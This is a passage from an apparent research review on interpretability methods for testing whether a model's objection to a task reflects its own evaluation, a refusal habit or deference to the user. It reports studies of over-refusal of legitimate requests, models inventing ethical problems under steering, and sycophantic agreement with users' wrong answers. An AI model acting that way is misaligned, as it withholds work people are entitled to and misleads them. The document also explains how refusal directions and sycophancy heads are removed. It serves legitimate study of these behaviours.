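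The researchers also used patching to find out when Gemma settles on a choice. They ran the same pair of tasks in both orders, then copied activations from one run into the other at the marker that closes the user's turn. This reversed the choice in 56.9% of runs, so the choice is often present before the first word of the reply, which supports measuring at that marker. However, the copied activations partly represented a position in the list. Copying still reversed about 31% of choices when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, compared with about 84% when the tasks were the same.

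### From choices to ethical warnings

A preference that shows up in forced choices may have no effect elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their entry won. A highly ranked outcome did not reliably lead to better work than a low-ranked one in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Overall, a blind panel of AI judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance.

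The models could vary their effort. Urging them to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Attaching success to a plainly harmful cause made the work worse, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman studied preferences between outcomes, so their result does not contradict the finding that a preference vector affects which task Gemma does. But it means an assessor needs evidence from situations where nobody offers the model a choice.

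The published result closest to the heater case is an experiment on ethical flagging in an appendix by Gilg and colleagues. They wrote nine long business requests, each with a hidden ethical problem. In one, a chief financial officer is drafting an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Each request also had a harmless version, in which a routine passage replaced the problem. Gemma replied five times to each version at each steering strength, and another AI model judged whether each reply raised the ethical problem.

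The researchers steered only the key passage, while Gemma was reading the prompt. Steering towards higher preference suppressed warnings that Gemma would otherwise have given. Steering towards lower preference, at 5% of the activations' size, made it invent ethical problems in the harmless twins. It flagged problems in 49% of replies (about 22 of 45, from nine scenarios with five attempts each), compared with none without steering. When the researchers instead steered a neutral passage of similar length in the same prompt, the rate was 2%, or about 1 of 45.

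The neutral passage is a good control because it shows that disturbing the prompt isn't enough to produce warnings. The effect depended on lowering the score of the passage where an ethical problem would have been. For the heater notice, an assessor could raise the score of the sentence about overheating and see whether the objection disappears, then do the same with a sentence about the mailing list.

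Still, a model can point out a problem and carry on without disagreeing, so a warning is not always an objection. The sample is also small, with nine scenarios on one model. And although a low score can produce a warning, Gemma's ordinary warnings may arise in some other way. A next step would be to test whether a passage's unsteered score predicts which problems the model mentions.

### Evaluation or compliance with the prompt

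Gilg and colleagues next tested whether a vector fitted to one character works for others. They gave Gemma prompts for six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character, and trained a probe for each persona and for the default assistant. For every pair of personas, the probe from one predicted the other's choices better than assuming that both had the same preferences. The average correlation was about 0.44. Steering with the default assistant's vector also controlled choices under every persona.

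The probes remained strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Among the six personas, a probe's scores correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of its training persona, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona it was scoring. If an assessor tells the model to act as a consumer-safety officer and scores the notice with the default assistant's probe, the result may reflect the assistant's preferences more than the officer's. With 2,000 tasks in total, increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71. The assessor still has to establish separately which persona is objecting.

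A more basic worry about all the prompted personas is that the vector might only track which task the prompt tells the model to pick. The evil character's prompt, for example, states that it wants to write threatening messages and that constructive tasks disgust it. A vector that did this would also predict choices, reverse under the evil prompt and control choices when steered.

The default assistant's results are some evidence that the direction doesn't represent obedience, because it received only the tasks, with no persona prompt to tell it how much to like them. Gilg and colleagues also tested 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained to have different characters. A probe from the ordinary version predicted each character's choices better than the ordinary version's own preferences did. For a deliberately misaligned character, the probe's correlation with its choices was 0.25, compared with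 −0.14 for the ordinary version's preferences. In at least one case, steering Gemma towards higher preference made it refuse a task as "beneath it", which would be odd if the direction represented obedience.

The default assistant's probe failed a harder test, in which Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist. The probe's scores correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and scores from the sadist's probe correlated with the default assistant's preferences at 0.05. Training may have created preferences that the original probe does not capture, or larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate.

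Some of the steering results have two possible explanations. When Gemma was given the evil prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life, it declined to play the character. Steering towards higher preference made it play the character enthusiastically. The steering vector might have raised the appeal of whatever the character likes, or it might have made the model follow the prompt more closely.

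For the heater notice, the compliance reading is less plausible when the default assistant receives the request with a neutral remark, because the prompt then states no preference about the task. The request still implies that the user wants a notice, but that should raise the score, if anything. With the uneasy remark, a low score could represent the user's apparent wish for an objection, so the assessor should give most weight to the score without that remark.

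### Goodness, truth and expected success

Even a direction unrelated to compliance may combine several properties. The heater notice could score lower because it is harmful, because it would leave readers with a false belief, or because the model expects to have trouble writing something acceptable.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found signs that models represent goodness and truth together. They had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and identified the direction along which its activations varied most. Positions along this direction correlated with the model's verdicts at 0.892. The direction also separated positive words from negative ones, and correct statements about alphabetical order from incorrect ones. They called it the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence means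 how good or bad something is and assent means agreeing that something is true. Steering along axes built in the same way changed value judgements and sentiment ratings in all eight models they tested.

The axes overlap less than some of the correlations suggest. The Valence-Assent Axis ranked the model's activations on the alphabet statements almost the same way as an axis built for truth, with a correlation of 0.995. But when Lu and colleagues compared the two axes entry by entry, the correlation was only 0.640. For the axis built from positive and negative words, the corresponding figures were 0.964 and 0.556. Different directions can rank items almost identically when the items differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the model accepts them. The axes might rank a set of tasks differently if the tasks varied in goodness and truth separately.

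The preference vector also responds to truth. Gilg and colleagues scored about 500 true and 500 false everyday claims, and the true ones averaged 1.9 standard deviations higher on Gemma. The gap reversed to −1.84 under a prompt describing a compulsive liar. The heater notice might therefore score low on the vector because it is misleading, whether or not the model evaluates misleading customers as wrong.

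When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards a wrong answer, it often invented premises to support that answer. In one case it claimed that "i" comes before "h" to justify putting "ice" before "house". A model could object to a task in the same way, by reaching a negative verdict first and then making an argument to fit it. A convincing explanation of why the notice would mislead people is therefore weak evidence that the explanation led to the verdict.

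A model's evaluation of a task may also depend on whether it expects to succeed. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that represents whether the model is on course to achieve its goal. They wrote conversations in which a player had to discover a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as including a dash. They compared the activations just before the player satisfied a known rule with those after. The value axis they found tracked the model's confidence on mathematics problems, and steering the model down this axis made it backtrack more.

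The name is misleading here because "value" means expected success. After the model was trained as an assistant, "is Taiwan China?" was among the prompts with the lowest readings. The model may expect any answer to go poorly without evaluating the question itself as bad. The heater request could also produce a low reading, because a notice that satisfies the company would fail the customers.

Jiang and colleagues partly separated expected success from desirability. They built another direction, the boundary axis, by comparing paragraphs written just before and just after the player first received positive feedback. Raising an option in the prompt along this axis increased how often the model picked it from 37.7% to 44.1%, while raising it along the value axis produced no increase. A direction that affects choices can therefore differ from one that represents confidence. Even the boundary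 axis may combine how good something is with how likely the user is to approve of it, and an assessor who suspects deference would need to tell those apart.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a related direction that represents how well or badly things are going for the model relative to its goals. The researchers found it by rewarding and punishing models in a maze made of neutral symbols. Steering with the vector for punished moves led models to give negative reports about themselves. A model could therefore say "I don't want to write this" because it represents things as going badly in general, without evaluating the notice itself.

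### Reading a low score on the defect notice

A single score for the heater notice is hard to interpret because the scale has no point that separates good tasks from bad ones. The assessor needs to compare the scores of matched versions. As an invented example, suppose the remark is neutral in every version, and the notice hiding the danger scores −2.1, the notice disclosing it −0.4, and the short-cord notice −0.2. All three are about equally dull and equally hard to write, so tedium and difficulty cannot explain much of the gap. The word "overheat" cannot explain it either, since the notice disclosing the danger scores almost as high as the short-cord notice.

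This result would show that the model distinguishes concealing a danger from similar tasks, along a direction associated with its choices. It would be evidence that the model isn't responding only to surface features of the text, especially if the uneasy remark barely changed the scores and a text encoder did not reproduce the gap. If the remark lowered the short-cord notice's score to −1.9, the vector would reflect the user's mood at least as much as the danger.

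Two more requests would help separate harm from falsehood. One is for a multiple-choice quiz with three wrong answers to every question, which contains many falsehoods but hurts nobody. The other is for an accurate list of the home addresses of customers who have complained, to be posted online. If the model evaluates harm, the address list should score far below the quiz. If the quiz scores as low as the heater notice, the vector may be responding mostly to falsehood.

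A low score would not show that the model objects on principle. Gemma's default assistant ranks a request about falsely claiming that herbal supplements reverse ageing among its least preferred tasks. It might avoid such requests because it evaluates deceiving customers as wrong, or because its training discouraged anything that looks like them. Either would lower the utility that the probe learned to predict, so the score would not distinguish between them. The score also would not verify the model's statement that it does not want to write the notice, because a model can rank tasks without accurately reporting its preferences.

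An ordinary score would be just as inconclusive. The vector may not fit the character that is objecting, as with the fine-tuned sadist. The reading may also be taken too early. The danger in the heater request takes some thought to recognise, so a model that reasons before it answers may not have recognised it by the end of the user's turn. The assessor can take a second reading after the reasoning and before the reply, but by then the model may already have written in its reasoning that the task is bad.

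## Comparing the objection with ordinary refusals

Even if the heater notice scores low on a preference vector, the model may be declining the request out of habit, as it would one for stolen card numbers, rather than because of a preference. To test this, an assessor can compare the model's activations on the heater request with those on requests it ordinarily refuses. That requires some understanding of how ordinary refusals work, and researchers have revised theirs considerably since 2024.

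### From one refusal direction to many

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To get candidate directions, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each template token between the user's text and the reply. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusals while changing little else. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones. In each model, a single direction seemed to be sufficient and necessary for refusal.

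One of their examples shows that a model's stated reason for refusing may have little to do with the cause. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B listed some. After the researchers added the refusal direction, it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The model produced a reason to fit the intervention, as happened when Lu and colleagues steered a model towards wrong answers.

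A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many directions that control refusal. Their program adjusted a direction in small steps until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them, with little effect on replies to harmless prompts. They then searched for whole regions in which every direction has these effects. Each region is a cone, which contains all the mixtures of a few basis directions that use no negative amounts:

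r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative

For example, the cone with basis directions b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1) contains every direction that points up and to the right, such as (0.6, 0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in a cone had only weak effects, but more dimensions remained effective in larger models.

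Cones make it harder to interpret the angle between two directions. In the example, (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with (0.6, 0.8) and 0 with (0, 1), yet all three directions would produce refusals. The direction for the heater objection may therefore belong to the same cone as a standard refusal direction even if the cosine between them is low.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They proposed a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting it. Refusal therefore seems to involve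 more than one mechanism, and an objection might share only some of them.

### What different kinds of refusal share

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. Some involved crime, hate speech or professional advice. Others involved incomplete or unanswerable questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treated the model as human. One category contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. None was a moral objection as such. For each category, the researchers built a direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not.

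They describe the typical cosine between two of these directions as 0.4 to 0.6, but the cosines on Gemma-2-9B varied much more. The directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete questions and mistaken refusals had a cosine of −0.06. Categories about safety or content policy formed one cluster, and those about missing information or abilities formed another. If the heater objection is an ordinary safety refusal, its direction should have a cosine well above 0.5 with the direction for crime.

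The 11 directions had similar effects despite their different angles. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along each one on 200 prompts, half of which it had refused before steering. At the main steering strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. They conclude that all the directions work like a single control knob for refusing.

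At that strength, though, the model was refusing nearly everything, so differences could hardly show. At moderate strengths, the safety directions raised refusals faster than the directions for incomplete or impossible requests. Steering also raised refusals more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, but this difference disappeared as the strength increased. An assessor who steers with a refusal direction and an objection direction should therefore compare their effects at strengths well below the point where the model refuses everything.

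The choice of direction did change the reasons the model gave. A direction built from questions that treated the model as human made it stress that it was not human, while the directions for crime and hate speech led it to make moral judgements. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts behind a safety direction, keeping the topics but inviting the model to refuse because it lacked the ability. Steering with the direction built from these new prompts raised the number of refusals that cited the model's abilities or nature from 6 to 26 out of 50. For instance, Gemma originally declined to explain human taxidermy on ethical and legal grounds, but after steering it declined because an AI cannot perform actions in the real world.

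Of five similar rewrites, three made the intended kind of reason appear in only 4 to 7 more replies out of 50, and two had no measurable effect. Still, the taxidermy example shows that a model can keep refusing while its stated reasons change completely. The moral wording of the heater objection may also depend on something separate from the decision to decline.

To see why different directions had such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few interpretable units called features. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active before a refusal than before an ordinary answer, and kept the top 1,000. At Gemma's layer 20, about 1,170 features appeared on at least one list, and about 890 of them appeared on all 11. The researchers describe this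 as a shared core of refusal features with a tail of specialised ones.

The refusals may have less in common than the overlap suggests. The researchers steered with only the top ten features from each list, and many features near the bottom of a list of 1,000 may have little to do with refusing. An AI model labelled some of the most widely shared features, and most of the labels describe kinds of request, such as requests for disinformation. Those features may represent what the user is asking for more than the decision to refuse.

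### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a more closely matched comparison between knowledge refusals, where the model declines because it cannot know the answer, and safety refusals, where it declines because answering would be harmful or break a policy. They wrote 213 sets of four requests on the same topic and in nearly the same words. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, a request for a real private individual's number, and two requests the model could properly answer. The researchers kept only the sets for which all six models they studied refused the first two requests and answered the other two.

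For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations between the refused requests and their answerable counterparts. At the layer where the two resulting directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues then split each direction into a shared part and a remainder. If k and s are the two directions, each of length one, the shared direction lies halfway between them:

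b = (k + s) / |k + s|

If the cosine between k and s is c, each direction has a shared part of length √((1 + c) / 2) and a remainder of length √((1 − c) / 2). For c = 0.75, the shared part is √0.875 ≈ 0.935 and the remainder is √0.125 ≈ 0.354.

The length of the shared part follows entirely from the cosine, so it adds no evidence. A shared part of 0.935 can make two directions seem nearly identical, even though directions at right angles would still have a shared part of √0.5 ≈ 0.707. An assessor who compares an objection with a refusal should report the cosine itself.

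Testing probes across the two kinds of refusal was more informative. Son and colleagues trained probes to distinguish safety refusals from their answerable counterparts, and these also identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on safety refusals can therefore respond to a request about a fictional person, even though the request is harmless. If it responds to the heater notice, it may only be detecting that the model is about to decline. The assessor should also train a probe on objections and test it on ordinary refusals, because accuracy can differ a great deal between the two directions.

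The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last layers, where the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy", while the knowledge direction favoured words about uncertainty or availability. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. If so, the model in the heater case might commit to declining before it settles on "misleading" as the reason.

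A model must distinguish a fictional person from a public figure before it can refuse a request about the first and answer one about the second. The last layers may only turn this earlier distinction into the words of the reply, so the reason need not be an afterthought.

### Harm, refusal and moral judgement

Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it might combine recognising harm with deciding to decline. Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extends that finding to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. At the end of the user's instruction, harmful and harmless requests lay about five standard deviations apart along a harm direction. That direction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the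 refusal direction measured at a later position. A model could therefore carry out a request it had registered as harmful, or decline one it had not.

Reblitz-Richardson then asks whether refusals also draw on a model's wider moral knowledge. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, whose developer has released copies saved throughout training. Directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text formed early in pretraining and changed only moderately when the model was trained as an assistant. But the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. Refusal seems to be mostly added later, when the model can already recognise moral subject matter.

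The test itself used patching between matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request's run into the other's and measured the resulting shift along two directions, just before the reply. One was the refusal direction. The other separated the model's approving moral verdicts from its disapproving ones. The next step was to repeat the patch with only the part that lay along a given number of moral directions:

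transfer = shift from the moral part of the patch / shift from the whole patch

If the whole patch moves the refusal measure by 0.08 and the moral part moves it by 0.02, the transfer is 0.25. On OLMo-3, the results at layer 16 were:

| Moral directions included | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Transfer to refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

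Adding moral directions beyond the third increased the effect on judgement but not on refusal. A single harm direction had a transfer to refusal of 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on recognising harm and use little of the broader moral content behind its judgements. For the heater notice, this would mean that a model might represent the notice as wrong but decline it for a narrower reason.

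The evidence for a gap between judgement and refusal is weaker than it looks in the table. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs of requests, and the last figure has a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.41. There is no interval for the gap between the two rows. The closest available comparison used a slightly different set of moral directions and found a difference of 0.21. Its interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so there may be no difference. The paper estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. A replication with 19 new pairs found a similar plateau for refusal, but it reused the original judgement figures.

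Harm does not explain most of the effect on refusal either, since the harm direction's transfer of 0.33 leaves about two thirds of the shift unexplained. In a separate test, removing the judgement direction from OLMo-3 made it refuse 12 more out of 100 harmful requests, while removing random directions changed none of its decisions. Judgement may therefore have some influence on refusal, although Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether that direction carries moral content or is another part of the refusal mechanism.

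In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusals seem to draw on much the same moral content as judgements do. Moral content had a transfer of 0.85 to refusal and 0.79 to judgement, while the harm direction alone had a transfer of 0.59 to refusal. Removing the refusal direction also lowered the model's accuracy on 48 moral questions from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. Removing the refusal direction caused no comparable drop in OLMo-3 or Qwen2.5-7B.

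The contrast between Llama and OLMo-3 depends partly on which layer was measured. The Llama figures have no intervals and come from layer 12, because Llama's refusals seemed to be determined before layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo-3's transfer was 0.43 to refusal and 0.53 to judgement, a gap of 0.10 rather than 0.42. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 19 pairs, the gap was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25. The paper reports only correlations for GPT-OSS-20B, and one of its steering results on Llama did not replicate. An assessor therefore cannot assume whether a model's refusals depend on its moral judgements without testing that model at several layers.

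GPT-OSS-20B also changed its decisions while reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument into its reasoning that a harmless request was dangerous, it refused in all seven cases. Arguments in the other direction reversed six of ten refusals, and five of ten on a second attempt. The rates are uncertain with so few cases, but a refusal score measured at the end of the prompt may not reflect a reasoning model's final decision.

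These results apply only partly to objections. The experiment measured shifts along internal directions in models that were not expressing disagreement with their instructions. The moral directions also came from comparing morally loaded text with neutral text, such as a description of returning extra change to a cashier and a description of counting the change. The directions may represent that a text concerns morality without representing whether an act is right or wrong, and a model has to represent an act as wrong to object to it on principle.

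### Refusing to help with unjust rules

Models' replies also suggest a gap between moral reasoning and the decision to decline. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, on 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. In most, the rule did not deserve compliance because nobody had the authority to impose it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. In the control cases, the rule was fair. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it left the user unable to do what they had asked, even if it offered sympathy or suggested a legal route.

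The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade rules that did not deserve compliance. They still refused 59.6% of these requests when helping required no independently dangerous knowledge. They refused about 96% of the requests to evade fair rules, so a rule's merits made some difference. In more than half of the refusals involving bad rules, the models refused even though they had discussed whether the rule deserved compliance. That share is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the AI judge credited too many replies with such discussion.

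Pattison and colleagues conclude that something overrides the models' moral reasoning. The models might also have weighed other considerations, such as legal trouble for the user. The AI judge marked about 70% of the unhelpful replies as raising a harm separate from the rule, though it overcounted these too.

Reversing the heater request can test whether the merits of a rule affect the model's decision. Suppose company policy forbids any mention of the danger, and the employee asks for help writing a notice that discloses it anyway. A model that objects to hiding the danger should be more willing to help with this request than with the original. If it declines both, it may be responding to any sign of misconduct. The prompt should make clear that the employee would face no serious consequences, since the model might otherwise decline to protect the employee from them.

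A model may help with the reversed request without distinguishing good rules from bad ones. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to break bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to break fair ones. The assessor should therefore include a request to break a sensible company policy, such as one that protects customers' addresses.

### Interpreting a match or a mismatch

Even if the heater request strongly activated the refusal direction, the objection could still rest on an evaluation of the task, because a model may use the same mechanism for every refusal. In Llama-3.1, moral content affected refusal and judgement about equally, as might happen if a moral evaluation drove a shared refusal mechanism.

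A separate direction does not make an objection principled. For example, the direction for incomplete questions differs greatly from the one for mistaken refusals, and neither concerns principle. An objection might have its own direction because it is longer than an ordinary refusal, uses a different tone, or tends to concern business documents. Noël found that the wording of the prompts can also change a direction. The assessor should therefore build the refusal direction twice, from unrelated sets of prompts, and check how closely the two versions agree before concluding that an objection is distinct.

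Removing a refusal direction needs a similar check. If the model still makes the heater objection after the removal, that is little evidence that the objection does not depend on refusal unless the same removal also affects ordinary refusals. Joad and colleagues built two refusal directions for Gemma from safety prompts in the same dataset and tested them on the same requests. Removing one turned 1.8% of the refusals into other replies, and removing the other turned 75.8%.

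The inputs to the refusal are more informative than the refusal direction itself. The assessor could adapt the patching experiment by copying activations from the harmless short-cord request into the request that hides the danger. In an invented example, the whole patch lowers the refusal measure by 2.0. The part along directions that track the model's evaluation of tasks lowers it by 1.2, the part along a harm direction by 0.5, and the part along random directions by 0.05. Dividing by 2.0 gives transfers of 0.60, 0.25 and about 0.03, which would suggest that the model's evaluation contributes to the refusal beyond its recognition of harm.

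If the harm direction accounted for most of the effect instead, a refusal habit would become more plausible, but the model could also be objecting because customers might get burned. That is a good reason to object, and a model could act on it without drawing on any broader moral knowledge. The version of the notice that discloses the danger helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that responds to the harm itself should be willing to write it.

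The studies of refusal all compare replies in which a model declines with replies in which it helps. But a model can object with or without refusing, so objection can be studied separately. Researchers could compare requests that a model carries out after voicing disagreement with similar requests that it carries out without comment. The model helps in both groups, so declining cannot explain any difference in activations. Researchers could then compare refusals that express disagreement with bare refusals such as "I can't help with that". If the same direction separates the replies in both comparisons, it is a better candidate for objection than any direction found from refusals alone. It might still represent a disapproving tone, so the researchers would have to check whether it also predicts which tasks the model avoids when nobody asks for its opinion.

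## Removing the user's opinion to see whether the objection survives

A model's refusal can depend on the user's opinion as well as on the task. Rerunning the heater request without the employee's remark shows how much the remark affects the refusal, but not how. It is also impractical when the user's view appears throughout a long conversation. An assessor can instead keep the text unchanged, find the attention heads that carry information about the user's apparent view, and disable them. If the objection depended on deference to the user, it should then weaken or disappear.

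### How an opinion reaches the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, located such heads in three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used four-choice questions about science, medicine and engineering, and wrote three prompts for each question. The plain prompt contains only the question. The opinion prompt adds that the user believes a particular wrong answer. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct answer and one wrong answer.

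Suppose the correct answer is helium, labelled D, and hydrogen is labelled B. The model answers D on the plain prompt. It answers B on the opinion prompt because it has adopted the user's mistake, and B on the label-swapped prompt because B now stands for helium. Attention heads that matter for both changes probably help to output answers in general, while those that matter only for the change caused by the opinion probably carry information about the user's opinion.

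The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly by itself, still answered correctly after every swap, and got wrong once the user stated a wrong opinion. Of the questions that Llama had shown it could answer correctly, it got 32.8% wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion.

They then patched activations from the plain run into the other two runs at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the answer it switched to. For the opinion prompt, the normalised logit difference is:

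(Δ after patching − Δ with the opinion) / (Δ without the opinion − Δ with the opinion)

If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 2.5 after patching, the score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch has undone three quarters of the opinion's effect. A patch that does nothing scores 0, and one that restores the original difference scores 1. The model's answer can change back well before the score reaches 1. In this example, it changes back once Δ rises above zero, at a score of 0.33.

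In Llama, patching into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, where the score jumped. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves its answer from that layer onward. Patching into the opinion run began to have an effect around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore influenced the activations at the last token several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

Earlier work had mostly seen the later step. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that seven models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the preference for the user's answer became dominant around layer 19. Wang and colleagues describe this as a late override of learned knowledge. "Override" is slightly misleading, because in their measurements the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt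 contained an opinion. An assessor who examined only the late layers of the heater run might see the objection forming and miss what the remark had contributed.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar division when they added a passage arguing for a wrong answer to the prompt. A few heads in the middle layers copied whichever option they attended to. Shallower heads responded to persuasive keywords in the passage and changed which option the later heads attended to. The pattern held in four model families. This division suggests that disabling the heads closest to the answer would be a mistake, because the model needs them to answer at all.

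### Opinion heads and what happens without them

Chen and colleagues next patched one head at a time. In the layers before answer retrieval, they found heads with a large effect on the opinion run and little effect on the label-swapped run. They call these opinion heads. Probes recovered the user's wrong answer from their output much better than the correct one. The important heads in later layers carried whichever answer the model was about to give.

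The questions were selected so that Llama gave the user's wrong answer on all of them. Patching the four strongest opinion heads from the plain run reduced that rate from 100% to 13.5%. The researchers also tried ablation, which sets a head's entire output to zero. Ablation is cruder because the head may have other functions, while patching from a matched prompt replaces only what the opinion changed. Even so, ablating a single head raised accuracy on the opinion prompts by as much as 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6. In Mistral and Gemma the opinion was spread over more heads, so patching four may not be enough in every model.

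The opinion heads do more than copy a letter from the prompt. Many of them also mattered when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". This is encouraging for the heater case, because the employee's remark contains none of the objection's words. The researchers also copied a head's output into a run on an unrelated question. Opinion heads raised the probability of the first user's wrong answer about a fifth as much as answer retrieval heads did. Chen and colleagues infer that opinion heads mainly carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which later layers have to look up in the prompt.

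Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were also among the ten strongest in the pretrained version of Llama, before its training as an assistant. That training more than doubled their average effect but barely changed the answer retrieval heads. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of models at successive stages of training and reached a compatible conclusion. After training on example conversations but before training on human preferences, the models already had at least 85% of their final sycophancy scores. Training a model to voice disagreement might therefore leave its tendency to follow users in place, which could then lead it to object when users seem to want an objection.

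### "Are you sure?" works through different heads

So far the user has always indicated a preferred answer. Chen and colleagues also tested a user who only expresses doubt: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They compared the effects of Llama's early heads across several forms of influence. In the original test, the user names the letter of a wrong answer before the model has replied:

| How the user exerts influence | Compared with | Correlation of the heads' effects | Top ten heads in common |
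|---|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open question | Original test | 0.85 | 8 |
| Rejects the model's answer and names another | Original test | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong answer in other words | Original test | 0.86 | 8 |
| Rejects the model's answer, asks "Are you sure?" and names nothing | Rejecting the answer and naming another | 0.27 | 4 |

The models relied on largely different heads when the user only expressed doubt. Probes showed that several of these pushback heads encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user had questioned it. The researchers suggest that the heads suppress that answer, making room for another. The evidence for suppression is indirect, and Gemma gave way to doubt on so few questions that the researchers could not analyse its heads. Even so, ablating the opinion heads does not remove every kind of social pressure, so an objection that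 survives might still be a response to the user.

The effect of each kind of pushback also varies by model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged correct answers to trivia questions in four ways. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer 49.7% of the time when asked whether it was sure and 37.7% of the time when the user said the answer was upsetting. Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite pattern, switching 37.8% and 52.4% of the time, respectively.

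The employee's "a bit off" is somewhere between an opinion and bare doubt. It expresses a view of the task without saying what the model should do, and it may also convey distress. An assessor has to use patching to find out which heads the phrase engages, because the wording alone isn't enough to tell.

### Removing a direction instead of heads

Ablating a sycophancy direction is easier than tracing heads, if a suitable direction exists. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for one that would predict, before the reply began, whether a model would abandon its answer. In a pilot on Qwen, their direction reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to build it. On questions held out from the full dataset, the best result was 0.582. The same procedure reached an AUROC of 1.000 when detecting whether the prompt contained any pushback, so it could find a direction when there was one. By contrast, *Sycophancy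 Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering a small set of attention heads can reduce reversals after "Are you sure?"

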